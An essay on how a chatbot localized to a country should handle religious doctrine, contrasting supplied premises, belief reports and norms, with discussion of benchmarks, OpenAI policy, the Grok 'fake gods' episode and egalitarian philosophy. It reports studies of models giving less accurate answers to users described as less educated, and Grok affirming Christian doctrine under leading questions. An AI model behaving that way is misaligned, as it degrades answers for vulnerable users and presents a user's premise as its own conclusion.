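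Philosophers disagree about W. Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us because we no longer exist once it comes, so on his view a dead man's wishes have no weight of their own. Joel Feinberg replied in *Harm to Others* (1984) that others can damage some of a person's interests, such as their reputation, after the person dies. English law protects a dead person's wishes in this case. A 1984 act requires local councils to arrange a funeral when nobody else does, and forbids them to cremate someone if they have reason to believe the person would have objected. An English official would therefore need only the belief report to reach the same decision as someone who thought the soul would suffer.

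The inputs can also lead to different advice when the family is alive. Suppose neither the son nor his father ever accepted the local majority's doctrine, and the father asked for cremation. A system given an accurate report of the family's beliefs would recommend cremation. A system given the doctrine as a premise would have a strong reason to recommend burial, because the premise applies to everyone and the father's disbelief wouldn't protect him from the fire.

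### Reasoning from a claim without accepting it

People often reason from claims they don't accept. A mathematician can assume that the square root of 2 is a fraction to prove that it isn't. A system can likewise say, "If the soul suffers when the body burns, burial would be kinder to your father." It can say this honestly even if it gives the doctrine a low probability, because it isn't claiming that the soul suffers.

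The problem arises when the answer leaves out the condition. If the developer puts the premise in instructions hidden from users, and the chatbot tells the son "your father would suffer", he will take this as the chatbot's own conclusion. If he had asked for an answer from within his faith, he would know what it assumed. So whether the answer is honest depends a great deal on who supplied the premise and whether the user knows about it.

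*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), an early benchmark, has 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, including one about what happens if you break a mirror. It counts a claim as true only if it is literally true of the real world, so a claim that holds only within a belief system or tradition doesn't qualify. By that standard, "you will have seven years of bad luck" is false, but "some people believe that breaking a mirror brings bad luck" is true. The benchmark also counts evasive answers such as "I have no comment" as truthful, and it measures separately how informative an answer is.

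*TruthfulQA* is now mainly of historical interest as a test, but its standard shows why the wording matters. Someone who believes in the soul thinks its survival is literally true, like the existence of the Moon, and not just true within a tradition. Under that standard, a claim correctly doesn't count as true just because "it's true for Catholics", but the standard can't establish whether the soul survives.

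A supplied premise also affects questions that the developer never considered. Suppose a fire chief in the same country asks whether to send a crew back into a burning house to recover a dead man's body. If the dead man's soul will suffer when his body burns, the system has a serious reason to say yes. Many people who profess the doctrine would probably refuse to risk a firefighter's life for this. They may not be certain of it, or they may hold it as what Neil Van Leeuwen calls a religious credence and apply it mainly to funerals. The developer's sentence doesn't include these doubts or limits.

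Premises for different countries can also contradict each other. Suppose a dead man has two sons who live in different countries. In one country, the developer has told the system that burning a body makes the soul suffer, and in the other, that it brings the soul peace. If both sons ask what will happen to their father, they will get opposite answers, at least one of which is false.

Facts about water don't cause this conflict, because one city's wells can be full while another's are low. The doctrines about burning apply to souls everywhere, so which one is true can't depend on the country where the question is asked. Some religious claims are local, and there could be a goddess in one river and none in the next. But a developer who supplies a universal doctrine as one country's circumstance has to give the system incompatible accounts of the same world.

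Something similar may already have happened by accident. *Urgent Concern*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, reports that GPT-4o answered a question about religion differently in Arabic and in English. According to the post, Arabic speakers shared screenshots of its answers as proof that Islam is the correct religion. This is one user's account, and OpenAI has since retired the model from ChatGPT, but the account shows how a locally worded answer could mislead people who assume a chatbot is impartial.

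A related experiment suggests that a description of the user can affect factual answers. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave three models short descriptions of a user before asking factual questions, some from *TruthfulQA*. The descriptions varied the user's education, command of English and country of origin. The models tended to answer less accurately when the user had less education, had weaker English or came from outside the United States. Those models are now old, and the researchers didn't vary religion, but the same method would work if they asked each question after "I am Catholic", after "I am Hindu" and without any description. The answer to whether a dead body can feel pain should be the same each time, but advice on what to include in the funeral could reasonably differ.

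### What a belief report leaves out

A belief report avoids the contradiction between the brothers. The reports that people in one country believe burning hurts the soul and that people in another believe it brings peace can both be true. A system can repeat either without misleading anyone, and it can use both when the brothers have to agree on a single funeral.

However, the report is about the son, while the son was worried about his father. Suppose a counselor could talk him out of his belief in an afternoon. If only the son's distress matters, this would be an excellent solution, because he could choose the cheaper funeral without guilt. If the doctrine is true, it would be a disaster, because his father would suffer and nobody would mind. The son would also see it as a disaster while he still held the belief. Secretly cremating the father and telling the son that his father had been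 buried would have the same result. A system with a rule against lying would reject that plan, but not out of concern for the father's soul.

Some believers might find it condescending to treat their doctrine as a fact about their psychology. The developer can avoid part of this problem by giving the system another principle, to help people do what they reasonably think is best for those in their care. The system would then recommend burial because the son believes it is better for his father, and the counselor's offer would no longer look like a solution. The developer can use this principle in every country, so it doesn't make the system's values local.

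The principle needs limits, though. If a mother believes that prayer will cure her daughter's pneumonia, helping her act on it could kill the girl. The system should rely on medical evidence and recommend a doctor. A belief report can't determine the advice by itself, so the developer also has to decide when the system should defer to a belief. That decision will reflect values about children, risk and religious freedom that people in different societies dispute.

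Very large stakes create another difficulty. In the example, the soul's suffering counted for little because the system's estimate of p was low. But if a doctrine says the suffering is endless, S has no upper limit, and even a tiny probability makes p × S larger than any funeral bill. The system would then recommend burial without being told to assume anything. This is the reasoning behind Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. A common objection is that rival doctrines can attach equally bad outcomes to the opposite choice. If the system knew of a doctrine that burial leads to endless suffering, it would have an infinite loss on each side and no way to compare them. A developer who uses belief reports therefore needs some rule that stops the largest threatened loss from always determining the recommendation.

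Belief reports can also help a system judge whether someone is unwell. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2025 to cover people who show signs of delusion or mania. The model should acknowledge a distressed person's feelings "without reinforcing inaccurate or potentially harmful ideas". Suppose the grieving son says that his father's soul is in pain. A report that most people around him believe such things is evidence that he isn't ill. If he says that his father is ordering him to stop eating, the system should urge him to get help, whatever the community believes about souls. A system reasoning from its developer's premise that the dead survive and suffer would be less able to recognize the danger, because the son's statement would fit that premise.

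A report about a whole country also doesn't show what this man believes. According to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026), the AllFaith benchmark researchers want models to recognize when religious resources are relevant without assuming that the user wants them. A chatbot could do this by asking the son whether his father had any religious wishes for the funeral. The answer would be more useful than the national figure, and it would still apply if father and son disagreed.

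### A rule without its reason

An advantage of supplying a norm, such as "recommend burial", is that anyone who reads it can see what the developer wants, and a tester can easily check whether the system complies. But a norm is a rule about what to do, so adding one changes the system's values. In the notation A = f(V, C), the norm alters V or dictates A directly. The developer can defend the rule, but not on the grounds that it leaves the system's values unchanged.

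The sentence "Burial is required here" can mean three things. It might mean that the law bans cremation, which is a fact a lawyer could check and a system should mention as it would a ban on watering lawns. It might mean that most people in the country condemn cremation, which is information about their opinions. Or it might be an order to the system, and only in that case is it a supplied norm. A developer who writes "burial is required here" for a country with no such law has presented a value as though it were a circumstance.

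A norm is also hard to extend to new cases because it doesn't include the reason burning is wrong. Some funeral homes now dissolve the body in heated water and alkali instead of burning it. If the son asks about this, "recommend burial" rules it out, but "do not recommend cremation" is unclear, since people often call the process water cremation, so the developer has to write another rule. A system with the supplied premise could at least work out that the body doesn't burn. A system with the belief report could ask the family whether they object to fire in particular or to any deliberate destruction of the body.

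OpenAI's general policy favors instructions over a model's own moral judgment. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI wants models to follow a chain of command even when some people would disagree with the result. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". By this reasoning, a religious charity's chatbot should generally obey an instruction to recommend burial. The policy leaves that moral choice to the charity but doesn't make it neutral, and the charity's users can judge the choice only if they know about it.

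### Survey answers as "cultural norms"

Developers and researchers don't always distinguish beliefs from norms. Wang, Zhu and Sang (2025), in *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, tried to make models answer more like the people of 18 countries by adding statements about each country to the prompt. They took 261 questions on 13 topics from the World Values Survey. For each topic, they gave a model five questions with a country's most common answers and had it write a "cultural norm" from each answer. The model then condensed these into a more general norm.

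Their example for religion in the United States consists mostly of belief reports. It includes the statements that the majority of Americans believe in life after death and that belief in heaven is "a significant and widely held cultural norm". Wang and colleagues define cultural norms as shared beliefs or values, together with the behavior that supports them, so a belief about what exists can count as one. Under this definition, a prompt leaves unclear whether a statement is a fact about Americans or a standard that the model should apply.

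The model also added theology to the survey answers. Respondents said whether they believe in hell, but the statement it wrote from their answers describes hell as a place of damnation for the wicked and attributes the belief to Christian influence. Many Americans who said yes would accept that description, but some may think of hell as separation from God, and others aren't Christian. A developer who builds belief reports this way may supply a more specific doctrine than the survey measured.

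The rest of the prompt makes the reports work more like premises. It casts the model as a real person with the country's cultural background, instructs it to answer honestly according to its own value system, and offers the cultural norms as a reference. Answering honestly here means staying true to the role. A model told that most Americans believe in heaven, and instructed to answer as an American, therefore has good reason to answer as if heaven exists.

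Wang and colleagues tested three small reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1. They scored each model by how close its answers came to each country's most common answers, with 100 for a perfect match, and averaged the scores over the 18 countries.

| Model | Nothing added | Norms from the most common answers | Norms from all answers in ranked order |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 61.22 | 61.66 | 61.11 |
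| R1-Llama-8B | 64.13 | 65.80 | 64.12 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 65.55 | 68.24 | 65.94 |

The best gain, 2.69 points, was statistically significant but closed only about 8 percent of the distance to a perfect score (2.69 / 34.45). Giving the largest model the five survey questions and answers without turning them into norms raised its score to 67.21. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from the survey data rather than from the model's restatement of it.

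Norms based on all the answers in ranked order did worse than norms based only on the most common one. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra information acted as noise. That was partly a result of their scoring, which rewarded models for matching the majority and so favored a method that ignored minorities. But a man arranging a funeral might need to know that a third of the country prefers cremation.

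The experiment also can't show whether religious beliefs lead to moral judgments. Wang and colleagues gave the model only the norms for the topic of each question, so the statements about God, heaven and hell appeared only with other questions about religion.

They also trained the largest model to apply such norms without seeing them in the prompt. One survey question asks whether the respondent would object to having drug addicts as neighbors. The original model, answering as an American, reasoned about compassion and didn't object. After training, it wrote about growing up in the United States, mentioned norms of health and safety, and gave the majority's answer. It had learned to give more weight to safety and to refer to an American childhood it never had, but it hadn't learned any new facts about drug addicts.

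### OpenAI's rules and its statement on religion

OpenAI's rule on taking an objective point of view asks for evidence on factual questions and a range of perspectives on most moral ones. A belief report fits this rule easily, because the model can tell the son that there is no medical reason to think a dead body feels pain, that his father's tradition teaches that the soul does, and that other traditions disagree. A supplied premise conflicts with the rule if the model presents it as established, and the instruction "recommend burial" conflicts with it if the model presents the recommendation as an impartial answer to a moral question.

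The objectivity rule is only a default. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes ChatGPT as "objective by default", with the aim of helping users explore several perspectives. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, which summarizes the February 2025 edition, lists the rule at the same level of authority as the rule against lying. A user can ask for an answer that assumes her faith is true, but a national setting that made ChatGPT assume a doctrine would go beyond what localization may change, unless a law required it.

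If ChatGPT knew only which country the son lived in, the rulebook's later warning against guessing which perspective a user wants would apply to him. A belief report about that country might justify asking him about religion, but not answering as though he had said he was a believer.

Relevant (2026), a Christian magazine, reports that on October 8 OpenAI also published an analysis of requests about religion made to ChatGPT from September 2025 to September 2026. ChatGPT receives more than 70 million such requests every week. About 22 million concern religious texts, 16 million concern practices, holidays and observance, and another 16 million concern beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance. Islam accounts for about 45 percent of the requests and Christianity for 34 percent.

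Many of these requests need only an accurate report of a tradition. According to Relevant, OpenAI found people asking ChatGPT to explain difficult passages and to find commentaries from their own tradition. If a Muslim asks what Islamic scholars teach about cremation, ChatGPT can say, without assuming anything about the soul, that they generally forbid it. The choice between premise, report and norm matters most for the 16 million requests about beliefs and guidance, about 23 percent of the total, though some of those will also be questions about what a religion teaches.

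Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible* reports OpenAI's view that AI should not act as "an arbiter of religious truth" or replace a spiritual guide. The company leaves those roles to individuals, religious leaders and congregations. It doesn't mention governments, although it offers them adapted versions of its models through its program for countries.

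An AI that declines to be an arbiter can't tell the son that his father's soul will suffer, or that there is no soul. This is hard to reconcile with the instruction to give evidence-based answers to factual questions, because "does my father still exist?" looks like a factual question. OpenAI could reply that the instruction applies only where there is scientific evidence to report, and that science can describe the body but can't settle every claim about the soul. That is reasonable, but the model must still decide which religious claims the evidence can settle, and a believer who thinks the Earth is 6,000 years old will regard that decision as a judgment on her religion.

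CEFE-AI, the consortium behind AllFaith, has adopted a similar policy. In slides for the G20 Interfaith Forum, it describes itself as pluralistic and denies being an arbiter of a "single truth" (CEFE-AI, 2026). But its researchers counted it as an omission when a model gave the age of the universe without mentioning creation narratives.

### Grok and the "fake gods"

A system can move quickly from acting on a belief to asserting it, as Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, did. Relevant (2026) reports that on October 1 an X user asked Grok to remove the "fake gods" from a picture of Jesus among other deities. Grok returned a picture of Jesus alone with the word "Done." In later replies, it wrote that Jesus "did not qualify" as a fake god and affirmed that he is the Son of God and that God raised him from the dead. Christianity Daily's *Grok AI Affirms Jesus as “Son of God”* reports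 that someone deleted the original post after it drew millions of views.

The request implied that some of the gods were fake but didn't specify which. Grok could have guessed that the user was a Christian and edited the picture to suit them, just as a florist can make a cross for a funeral without believing in the resurrection. Grok may not even have made that guess. Townhall's *AI Model ‘Affirms’ the Gospel and Doubles Down* (2026), a sympathetic account in a conservative outlet, mentions X users who found that Grok kept whichever god was in the center of the picture. If they are right, the first reply reflected the composition of the image rather than any theological judgment.

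In the later replies, Grok defended the edit with reasons. It told one user that Jesus has "uniquely strong contemporary historical attestation" and that most of the other figures are mythological. It told another that no primary sources from his lifetime name him, though Paul, Josephus and Tacitus mention him within about a century. The second answer is closer to what historians say, and it contradicts the first on whether the evidence is contemporary. Nearly all historians accept that Jesus existed, but neither answer supports Grok's theological conclusion, because evidence that he existed doesn't show that he was a god.

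The affirmation came in response to leading questions. One user asked whether Grok confessed that Jesus is the Son of God and believed that God raised him, following the wording of a verse in Paul's letter to the Romans. Grok may have adopted the questioner's outlook as a premise, or its training may have inclined it to answer this way. The published exchanges aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Researchers could ask the same questions about Krishna or Muhammad, first as a believer would and then as a skeptic would, and see which answers changed.

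IBTimes UK's *Grok AI Chatbot Stated Jesus Did Not Qualify as a Fake God* (2026) adds that Grok disclaimed any personal religious belief. But people usually take "I affirm" to express the speaker's own view, and the users who celebrated didn't read it as a summary of someone else's doctrine. Grok's developers might cite the disclaimer to argue that "I affirm" meant only that the statement agrees with Christian teaching. Grok could have conveyed that teaching accurately by saying "Christians believe that Jesus is the Son of God", and explained the picture by saying "from a Christian point of view, the other gods are false".

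Two days later OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote on X that he was very uncomfortable with people ascribing "religious force" to AI models and considered it a real safety issue. Relevant notes that he didn't mention Grok. His concern also applies to the funeral. If the son thinks a chatbot has special access to the truth about souls, even a carefully worded "if your tradition is right" may sound to him like confirmation, and the developer can't prevent this by choosing the right kind of input.

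## Whether it respects believers to treat belief as a circumstance

Some believers would resent a chatbot that treated their doctrine as a fact about their psychology. Political philosophers have argued about a similar complaint since the 1980s, but they use "circumstance" in another sense. To them it means something a person isn't responsible for, such as being born blind, and for which others may owe her compensation. They disagree about whether a costly faith belongs in that category.

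### Dworkin's line between a person and her circumstances

In *What Is Equality?* (1981), Ronald Dworkin asked what an equal society should distribute equally. He set aside political power and compared two answers. Equality of welfare would make people's lives equally enjoyable, or satisfy their preferences to the same degree. Equality of resources would give people equal means to use as they chose. Dworkin preferred resources, partly because equal welfare would oblige society to spend more on people with expensive tastes. His example is Louis, who trains himself to want plovers' eggs and old claret and then needs more money than his neighbors to be as happy as they are.

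Dworkin supported this by distinguishing a person from her circumstances. In passages that his critic G. A. Cohen quotes in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (1989), Dworkin counts physical and mental powers as circumstances. He assigns to the person her tastes and ambitions, along with the beliefs and attitudes that define what a successful life would be like. On his view, society should compensate someone for a weak leg but not for an expensive ambition. To decide how much compensation people are owed, he imagines them buying insurance. Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24* explain that the buyers know their ambitions but not whether they have a handicap. They could insure against blindness but not against being devout, because they would already know whether they were.

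So for Dworkin, a religious conviction about how to live is not a circumstance. A woman who thinks she owes God a pilgrimage has a view about what would make her life a success, and the fare is her own responsibility. The belief that the soul suffers when the body burns is harder to place. A son who holds it wants to avoid hurting his father, as almost any son would, and the belief only affects how he does that. In the notation A = f(V, C), the belief might still belong in C. Treating it as an input to advice doesn't settle who should pay for the burial, so a developer can accept Dworkin's distinction and still list the belief among the son's circumstances in the earlier sense.

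Dworkin made an exception for cravings that a person wishes he didn't have, which he treated as handicaps. This could apply to a man who left his church years ago and no longer believes in hell, but still wakes up terrified of it. His devout neighbor may be just as frightened, but she thinks her fear is appropriate, so it wouldn't count as a handicap. Cohen objects that some people with strong cravings never reflect on them enough to disown them, and that it would be unfair to refuse them help for that reason.

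### Cohen's line between choice and luck

Cohen thinks Dworkin was wrong about which disadvantages egalitarians should compensate. He thinks they should consider whether a disadvantage comes from choice or from luck. He agrees that Louis should get no extra money, but only because Louis chose to develop his taste. He contrasts Louis with Paul, who loves photography but can't afford it. Paul could afford fishing, which is cheap and which Fred loves, but Paul hates fishing and can't help hating it. Dworkin's theory gives Paul no claim to help, whereas Cohen would subsidize his photography.

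This rule seems to have the awkward consequence that if a strict faith makes a believer miserable, her misery is bad luck and society owes her something for it. Most people acquire a faith as they acquire a language, through their upbringing. Cohen adds that a convinced believer doesn't choose to keep her belief any more than Cohen chooses to keep believing that the world is round.

The philosopher Thomas Scanlon had already called this result odd. In a 1986 article that Cohen quotes, he imagined compensating someone for having acquired a religion that is especially demanding or causes a lot of guilt. He thought that lightening a religious burden might defeat its purpose. He also thought that calling the burden bad luck was incompatible with seeing it as a matter of conviction, which a person holds to because she thinks it is right.

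Cohen responded by adding a condition. Society should compensate people for disadvantages that they didn't choose *and* would choose not to suffer. A believer who feels guilty because she thinks she has sinned wouldn't choose to be rid of the guilt while the sin remained. But a poor or disabled man whose faith requires a pilgrimage would happily be rid of the cost of transport, and Cohen sees nothing strange in his asking for help with it.

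The table applies each rule to several cases, assuming that nobody chose their religion. "Yes" means the person has some claim to help, though other considerations could outweigh it.

| Case | Dworkin's rule | Cohen's first rule | Cohen's revised rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louis trained himself to need plovers' eggs | No | No | No |
| Paul can't help loving photography, which is expensive | No | Yes | Yes |
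| A woman feels guilt that she thinks she deserves | No | Yes | No |
| A man's faith requires a monument, and stone happens to be expensive | No | Yes | Yes |
| A man's faith requires a monument because it is expensive | No | Yes | No |

The last two cases differ only in the reason for the expense. In the first, the man would welcome cheaper stone, while in the second, cheap stone would spoil the sacrifice. The son at the funeral home is like the first man in that he would be glad if burial cost less. But he wouldn't want to lose his horror at cremation, because that would mean becoming indifferent to something he thinks would hurt his father.

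Cohen says that his revision has almost no effect on policy, but it lets the believer's own view help determine whether she has a burden. He isn't sure that her view should always settle the question. Suppose a man is miserable because he believes that God has ordered him to suffer. We are sure that he is wrong, but nobody can persuade him. Cohen asks whether we might quietly give him priority for scarce recreational facilities, and why his belief should be "sovereign here". Giving him priority might be kind, but he would probably be insulted to learn the reason.

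### Jones and Barry on bearing the cost

Peter Jones, in "Bearing the Consequences of Belief" (1994), argues that people don't choose their beliefs as they choose a hobby. To believe something is to think it true, so a woman can't come to believe that God forbids work on Saturday just by deciding to. This is a point about the logic of belief, and Jones accepts that people's psychology can be less tidy. But he still holds that the consequences of her belief are hers to bear, because it is her own view of how things are and what they require of her, not a piece of luck like a broken leg. If she could pass those consequences on, people who think she is mistaken would have to bear the burden of a duty they don't recognize.

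In *Culture and Equality* (2001), Brian Barry contrasts someone who can't drive because of a physical disability with someone whose religion forbids driving. In a passage quoted in Stéphane Courtois's *Multiculturalism and Equal Treatment* (2009), Barry says that a wheelchair user would rightly resent having her need compared to an expensive taste, and that a believer would equally reject having her faith compared to an unwelcome disability.

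Barry describes the believer as someone who freely embraces her religion, which seems open to Cohen's point about upbringing. But when the philosopher Susan Mendus read him as saying that everything is either chance or choice, he denied it. He replied that people can't complain about being unable to achieve their ends if there is a legitimate reason for the law that stops them. Someone can accept this whether or not believers choose their faith. According to Courtois, Barry would let a Sikh boy wear his turban to school, because the school had no good reason for a dress code that excluded it, but wouldn't exempt Sikh motorcyclists from a crash helmet law, because that law serves a legitimate purpose.

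These judgments reflect a dispute about the word "opportunity." Sune Lægaard (2022), in *Equality of Opportunity and Religion*, recounts how Barry traced the word to Portunus, the Roman god of harbors. For Barry, a ship has an opportunity to sail when the wind and tide are right, even if the crew stay in port because of a bad omen. Bhikhu Parekh, whom Barry was answering, thinks that an option isn't an opportunity for someone who lacks the cultural disposition to take it. Lægaard objects that Parekh seems to require society to accommodate people simply because they are unwilling to do something, and that Barry ignores how much more an option may burden one person than another.

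The crew might reject both accounts. Barry treats the omen as their reason for declining to sail, and Parekh treats their belief in it as something that limits them. Both accounts are about the crew, but the crew think the omen is about the sea, and that any ship that leaves harbor today will sink, whoever is on board.

### The argument from disrespect

The crew's complaint can be turned into an argument against treating any religious belief as a circumstance:

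1. Believers hold their beliefs as true.
2. To treat a belief as a condition to be accommodated is to set aside its claim to truth.
3. Anyone who sets aside a belief's claim to truth fails to take the believer seriously.
4. So treating a religious belief as a condition to be accommodated fails to take the believer seriously.

The first premise fits the crew and the son at the funeral home. It fits less well if Neil Van Leeuwen is right that many believers hold doctrines differently from factual beliefs, or where ritual matters more than doctrine. But even people with no settled view on whether a doctrine is literally true may object to having it treated as a feeling. Jones (2019), in an essay on free expression, notes that believers who protest at an attack on their religion are usually concerned with the wrong done to something sacred, not with their own distress. A builder who bulldozes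 a shrine and apologizes for upsetting the worshippers has missed that they are angry about the destruction of the shrine.

Whether the second premise is true depends on what the accommodation involves. Compensating a woman for bad luck in acquiring her faith implies a judgment on that faith, because people don't normally call it bad luck to learn an important truth. Serving her a halal meal in a hospital implies no such judgment, because the meal is the same whether or not the cook believes God gave the dietary law.

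This also weakens the contrast with disability. *Reasonable Adjustments vs. Indirect Discrimination*, a legal article on Britain's Equality Act, argues that religious practice needs the individual approach that the law already takes to disability. An employer might change a woman's shift so that she can pray, much as he would move a desk to make room for a wheelchair. He can do both without thinking that either employee has suffered a misfortune. So even if Barry is right that a faith is not like a disability, he may be wrong about how an employer should respond to it.

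The third premise is most convincing in personal relationships. Suppose a woman tells her brother that their aunt has been stealing from their mother. He could ask for evidence, argue or call the police. If he only asks how long she has been feeling this way, he has stopped treating her as someone who might be right. In 1962 the philosopher P. F. Strawson called this taking an "objective attitude" to a person, which means seeing her as someone to manage or treat and no longer as someone to reason with. The man who got the tennis court could also complain that he was treated this way.

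Believers don't want to debate their beliefs with everyone. A prisoner who asks for a kosher meal doesn't want to discuss Leviticus with the kitchen staff. If the staff had to judge his religion before feeding him, he would have to persuade them to get his meal, and members of unpopular faiths would fail more often. A state or service that accommodates a belief without judging it spares believers this test.

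American courts have had to consider the alternative, which is to judge whether a belief is true. In 1944 the Supreme Court ruled on the fraud prosecution of members of the Ballard family, who claimed supernatural healing powers and collected money by mail. The Court held that a jury could decide whether the Ballards sincerely believed their claims, but not whether the claims were true. Justice Robert Jackson doubted that jurors could separate the two questions, because people struggle to accept that anyone believes what they themselves find incredible. His doubt also applies to officials who check the sincerity of requests for religious exemptions, so declining to judge a doctrine may not fully protect those who hold it.

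One can also take a believer seriously without assessing her doctrine. Courtois bases accommodation on respect for people as ethical subjects, drawing on the philosophers Amy Gutmann and Paul Bou-Habib. Gutmann speaks of conscience, the ultimate ethical commitments that a person experiences as binding. Bou-Habib speaks of integrity, which a person keeps by doing what she believes to be her duty. An atheist who refuses to fight in a war can therefore have as strong a claim to accommodation as a Quaker. Accommodation isn't automatic, because it mustn't take the same opportunity away from other people and has to be weighed against the purpose of the law.

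On this account an official treats the believer as someone acting for reasons, whereas Strawson's objective attitude does not. The account also allows that a woman can be fully responsible for her convictions and still be owed some room to live by them, while Barry does not separate her responsibility from what others owe her. Egalitarians have other grounds for the same conclusion. Jonathan Seglow, in *Religious Accommodation*, appeals to the equal status of people who cooperate in a society, though he cites later work by Jones that doubts whether accommodation has much to do with equality.

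Some believers will still think this misses the point. A Quaker refuses to fight because she thinks God forbids killing, not because she wants to preserve her integrity. Melissa Moschella, in *Beyond Equal Liberty*, argues that religion, understood as harmony with the transcendent source of existence, is a distinct human good that deserves more legal protection than other commitments of conscience. A state that followed Moschella would protect religion for a reason closer to the believer's own. But it would have to accept that seeking this harmony is good for people, and many atheists would say no such source exists.

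### Rawls on shared rules

John Rawls tried to explain how people who disagree this deeply could share a set of laws. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he calls a doctrine "comprehensive" if it covers what is valuable in life as a whole, including ideals of character and personal conduct. Catholicism is one example, and utilitarianism applied to all of life is another. Rawls thought that in a free society reasonable people would go on disagreeing about such doctrines, even if they reasoned carefully and in good faith. He therefore wanted society's basic rules to rest on a political conception of justice that doesn't depend on any of these doctrines. Boston Review's *If You're An Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* describes this conception as compatible with many philosophies of life, religious and secular.

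A Catholic, a Buddhist and an atheist could all support a law that lets families choose between burial and cremation. The Catholic might support it because she thinks faith must be free, the Buddhist because coercion causes suffering, and the atheist because he values autonomy. Rawls calls such an agreement an overlapping consensus. None of the three has to give up a belief or hear the state call it false. Each supports the law for their own moral reasons, so they would not abandon it if their side grew stronger. But if the state banned cremation on the grounds that burning hurts the soul, it would be imposing a reason that the atheist could reasonably reject.

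Dworkin was willing to rely on more controversial premises than Rawls was. Matthew Clayton, discussing Dworkin's later book *Sovereign Virtue*, notes that Dworkin defended liberal equality with a contested theory of what makes a life go well, which he called the challenge model. A believer who rejects that theory has a reason to reject Dworkin's line between a person and her circumstances, and Rawls wanted to avoid giving her that kind of reason.

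Many religious writers think he failed, because leaving religion out of shared reasons is itself a secular position. The philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff argued in the 1990s that some people's religion requires them to base their political decisions on it. They would have to act against their faith to follow a rule that limits them to other reasons. An atheist who argues about cremation in terms of cost and public health usually has nothing comparable to leave out.

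Rawls replied that the restraint also applies to secular comprehensive doctrines, so a lawmaker can't justify a law simply by saying that there is no God or that pleasure is the only good. He added in 1997 that people may give religious reasons in public debate at any time, provided they also offer proper political reasons in due course. He was thinking mainly of constitutional questions and basic justice, not everyday conversation.

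These replies answer the charge that Rawls assumes religion is false, because a judge who doesn't rule on the resurrection hasn't denied it. Some theorists, however, allow the state to take sides. According to Michael McConnell (2013), a critic of the legal philosopher Brian Leiter, Leiter holds that a state may adopt an openly "irreligious" vision of the good and may selectively deny religious people equal access to public resources. Believers have much more to fear from such a state than from one that doesn't rule on whether their religion is true.

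The charge that restraint favors secular outcomes is harder to answer. Suppose that parents who are Jehovah's Witnesses refuse a blood transfusion for their daughter, and doctors expect her to die without it. A judge orders the transfusion. He can rely on the medical evidence without saying that the parents are wrong about what God commands, but if they are right, he has ordered something that God forbids. The order may well be correct, since the daughter hasn't accepted her parents' faith as an adult and would lose the chance to decide if she died, but the parents have no reason to regard it as neutral.

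### When the adviser does the classifying

A court makes decisions that bind people who disagree, while a chatbot often talks to one believer who has asked what to do. Suppose a Muslim woman writes that she feels guilty because she has slept through the dawn prayer for a month. A system that treats her faith as a condition to accommodate might suggest breathing exercises to ease the guilt. But she thinks the problem is the missed prayers, and her guilt isn't a burden to relieve under Cohen's revised rule, because she wouldn't choose to lose it while the prayers remain unsaid. The system could explain what Muslim scholars teach about making up missed prayers and help her get up earlier. It can do this with a belief report, without ruling on whether God requires the prayers. If she asks directly whether God will forgive her, silence may seem evasive from an adviser, though it would be proper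 from a judge. The system can still tell her what her tradition teaches and say that it can't confirm the teaching, as a friend of another faith might.

A chatbot's user also has less chance to notice how the system has classified her belief. The parents in court know what the judge decided and can appeal. The user may never learn that the system has treated her statements about God as information about her mood, which may also affect its answers about her marriage or her father's funeral. But she can correct a chatbot mid-conversation, which is hard to do with a law or a benefits form. If she writes that she was asking about her duty and not her feelings, the system has better evidence of what she wants than any classification its developer made in advance.

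## Who may say what a society believes

A developer who adapts a chatbot to a whole country has to choose its religious content before anyone there uses it. Users can correct its misunderstandings of their faith only after it has answered. Premise 5 of the argument for supplying religion as context is that someone may legitimately make this choice. Governments, survey researchers, religious authorities and users could each claim the right to make it, and in several countries a state body or a company has already done so.

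### The arithmetic of a national setting

Malaysia is a good test case because it is religiously mixed and has a chatbot designed for Muslims. Its 2020 census counted 32.4 million people, of whom 63.5 percent were Muslim, 18.7 percent Buddhist, 9.1 percent Christian and 6.1 percent Hindu. The other 2.7 percent or so followed another religion, had none or gave no answer. A setting that treats every user as a Muslim would be wrong for 36.5 percent of the population, or about 11.8 million people.

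A developer might think it fairer to assign each user a religion at random, in proportion to the census. This gives a Hindu some chance of a correct description, but it makes more mistakes overall. If we count the last group as a single category, the share of users it gets right is the sum of the squared shares:

.635² + .187² + .091² + .061² + .027² ≈ 0.45

So the random method would be wrong about 55 percent of users, compared with 36.5 percent for the majority setting.

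Official records also miss people who have left a faith. Malaysia's constitution defines a Malay partly as someone who professes Islam. Lina Joy, who came from a Malay Muslim family, became a Christian and asked the government to remove the word "Islam" from her identity card. In 2007 the Federal Court ruled, by two votes to one, that she first needed confirmation from the Islamic authorities that she had left the religion. Her card continued to list her as a Muslim, although she had told the government she wasn't one. Nobody knows how many people are in her position, because official records count them as Muslims.

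A setting that includes doctrines fits even fewer people. Suppose a developer lists five beliefs, each held by 90 percent of Malaysian Muslims independently of the others (these figures are invented). Only 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, of Muslims would hold all five. That is about 12 million people, well under half the country, even though a majority of the country holds each belief. Real beliefs tend to go together, so the true figure would be higher, but a profile assembled from majority answers can still describe a minority.

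It may be unclear whose beliefs to count. Nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar are foreigners, many of them Hindus and Christians from South Asia and the Philippines. A developer who asks what people in Qatar believe will get different answers depending on whether they count only citizens or everyone who might use the chatbot.

A belief report avoids some of these errors. A system that has been told most people in Malaysia are Muslim can warn a visitor that many restaurants serve no pork, without assuming anything about the visitor's faith.

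### The case for local choice

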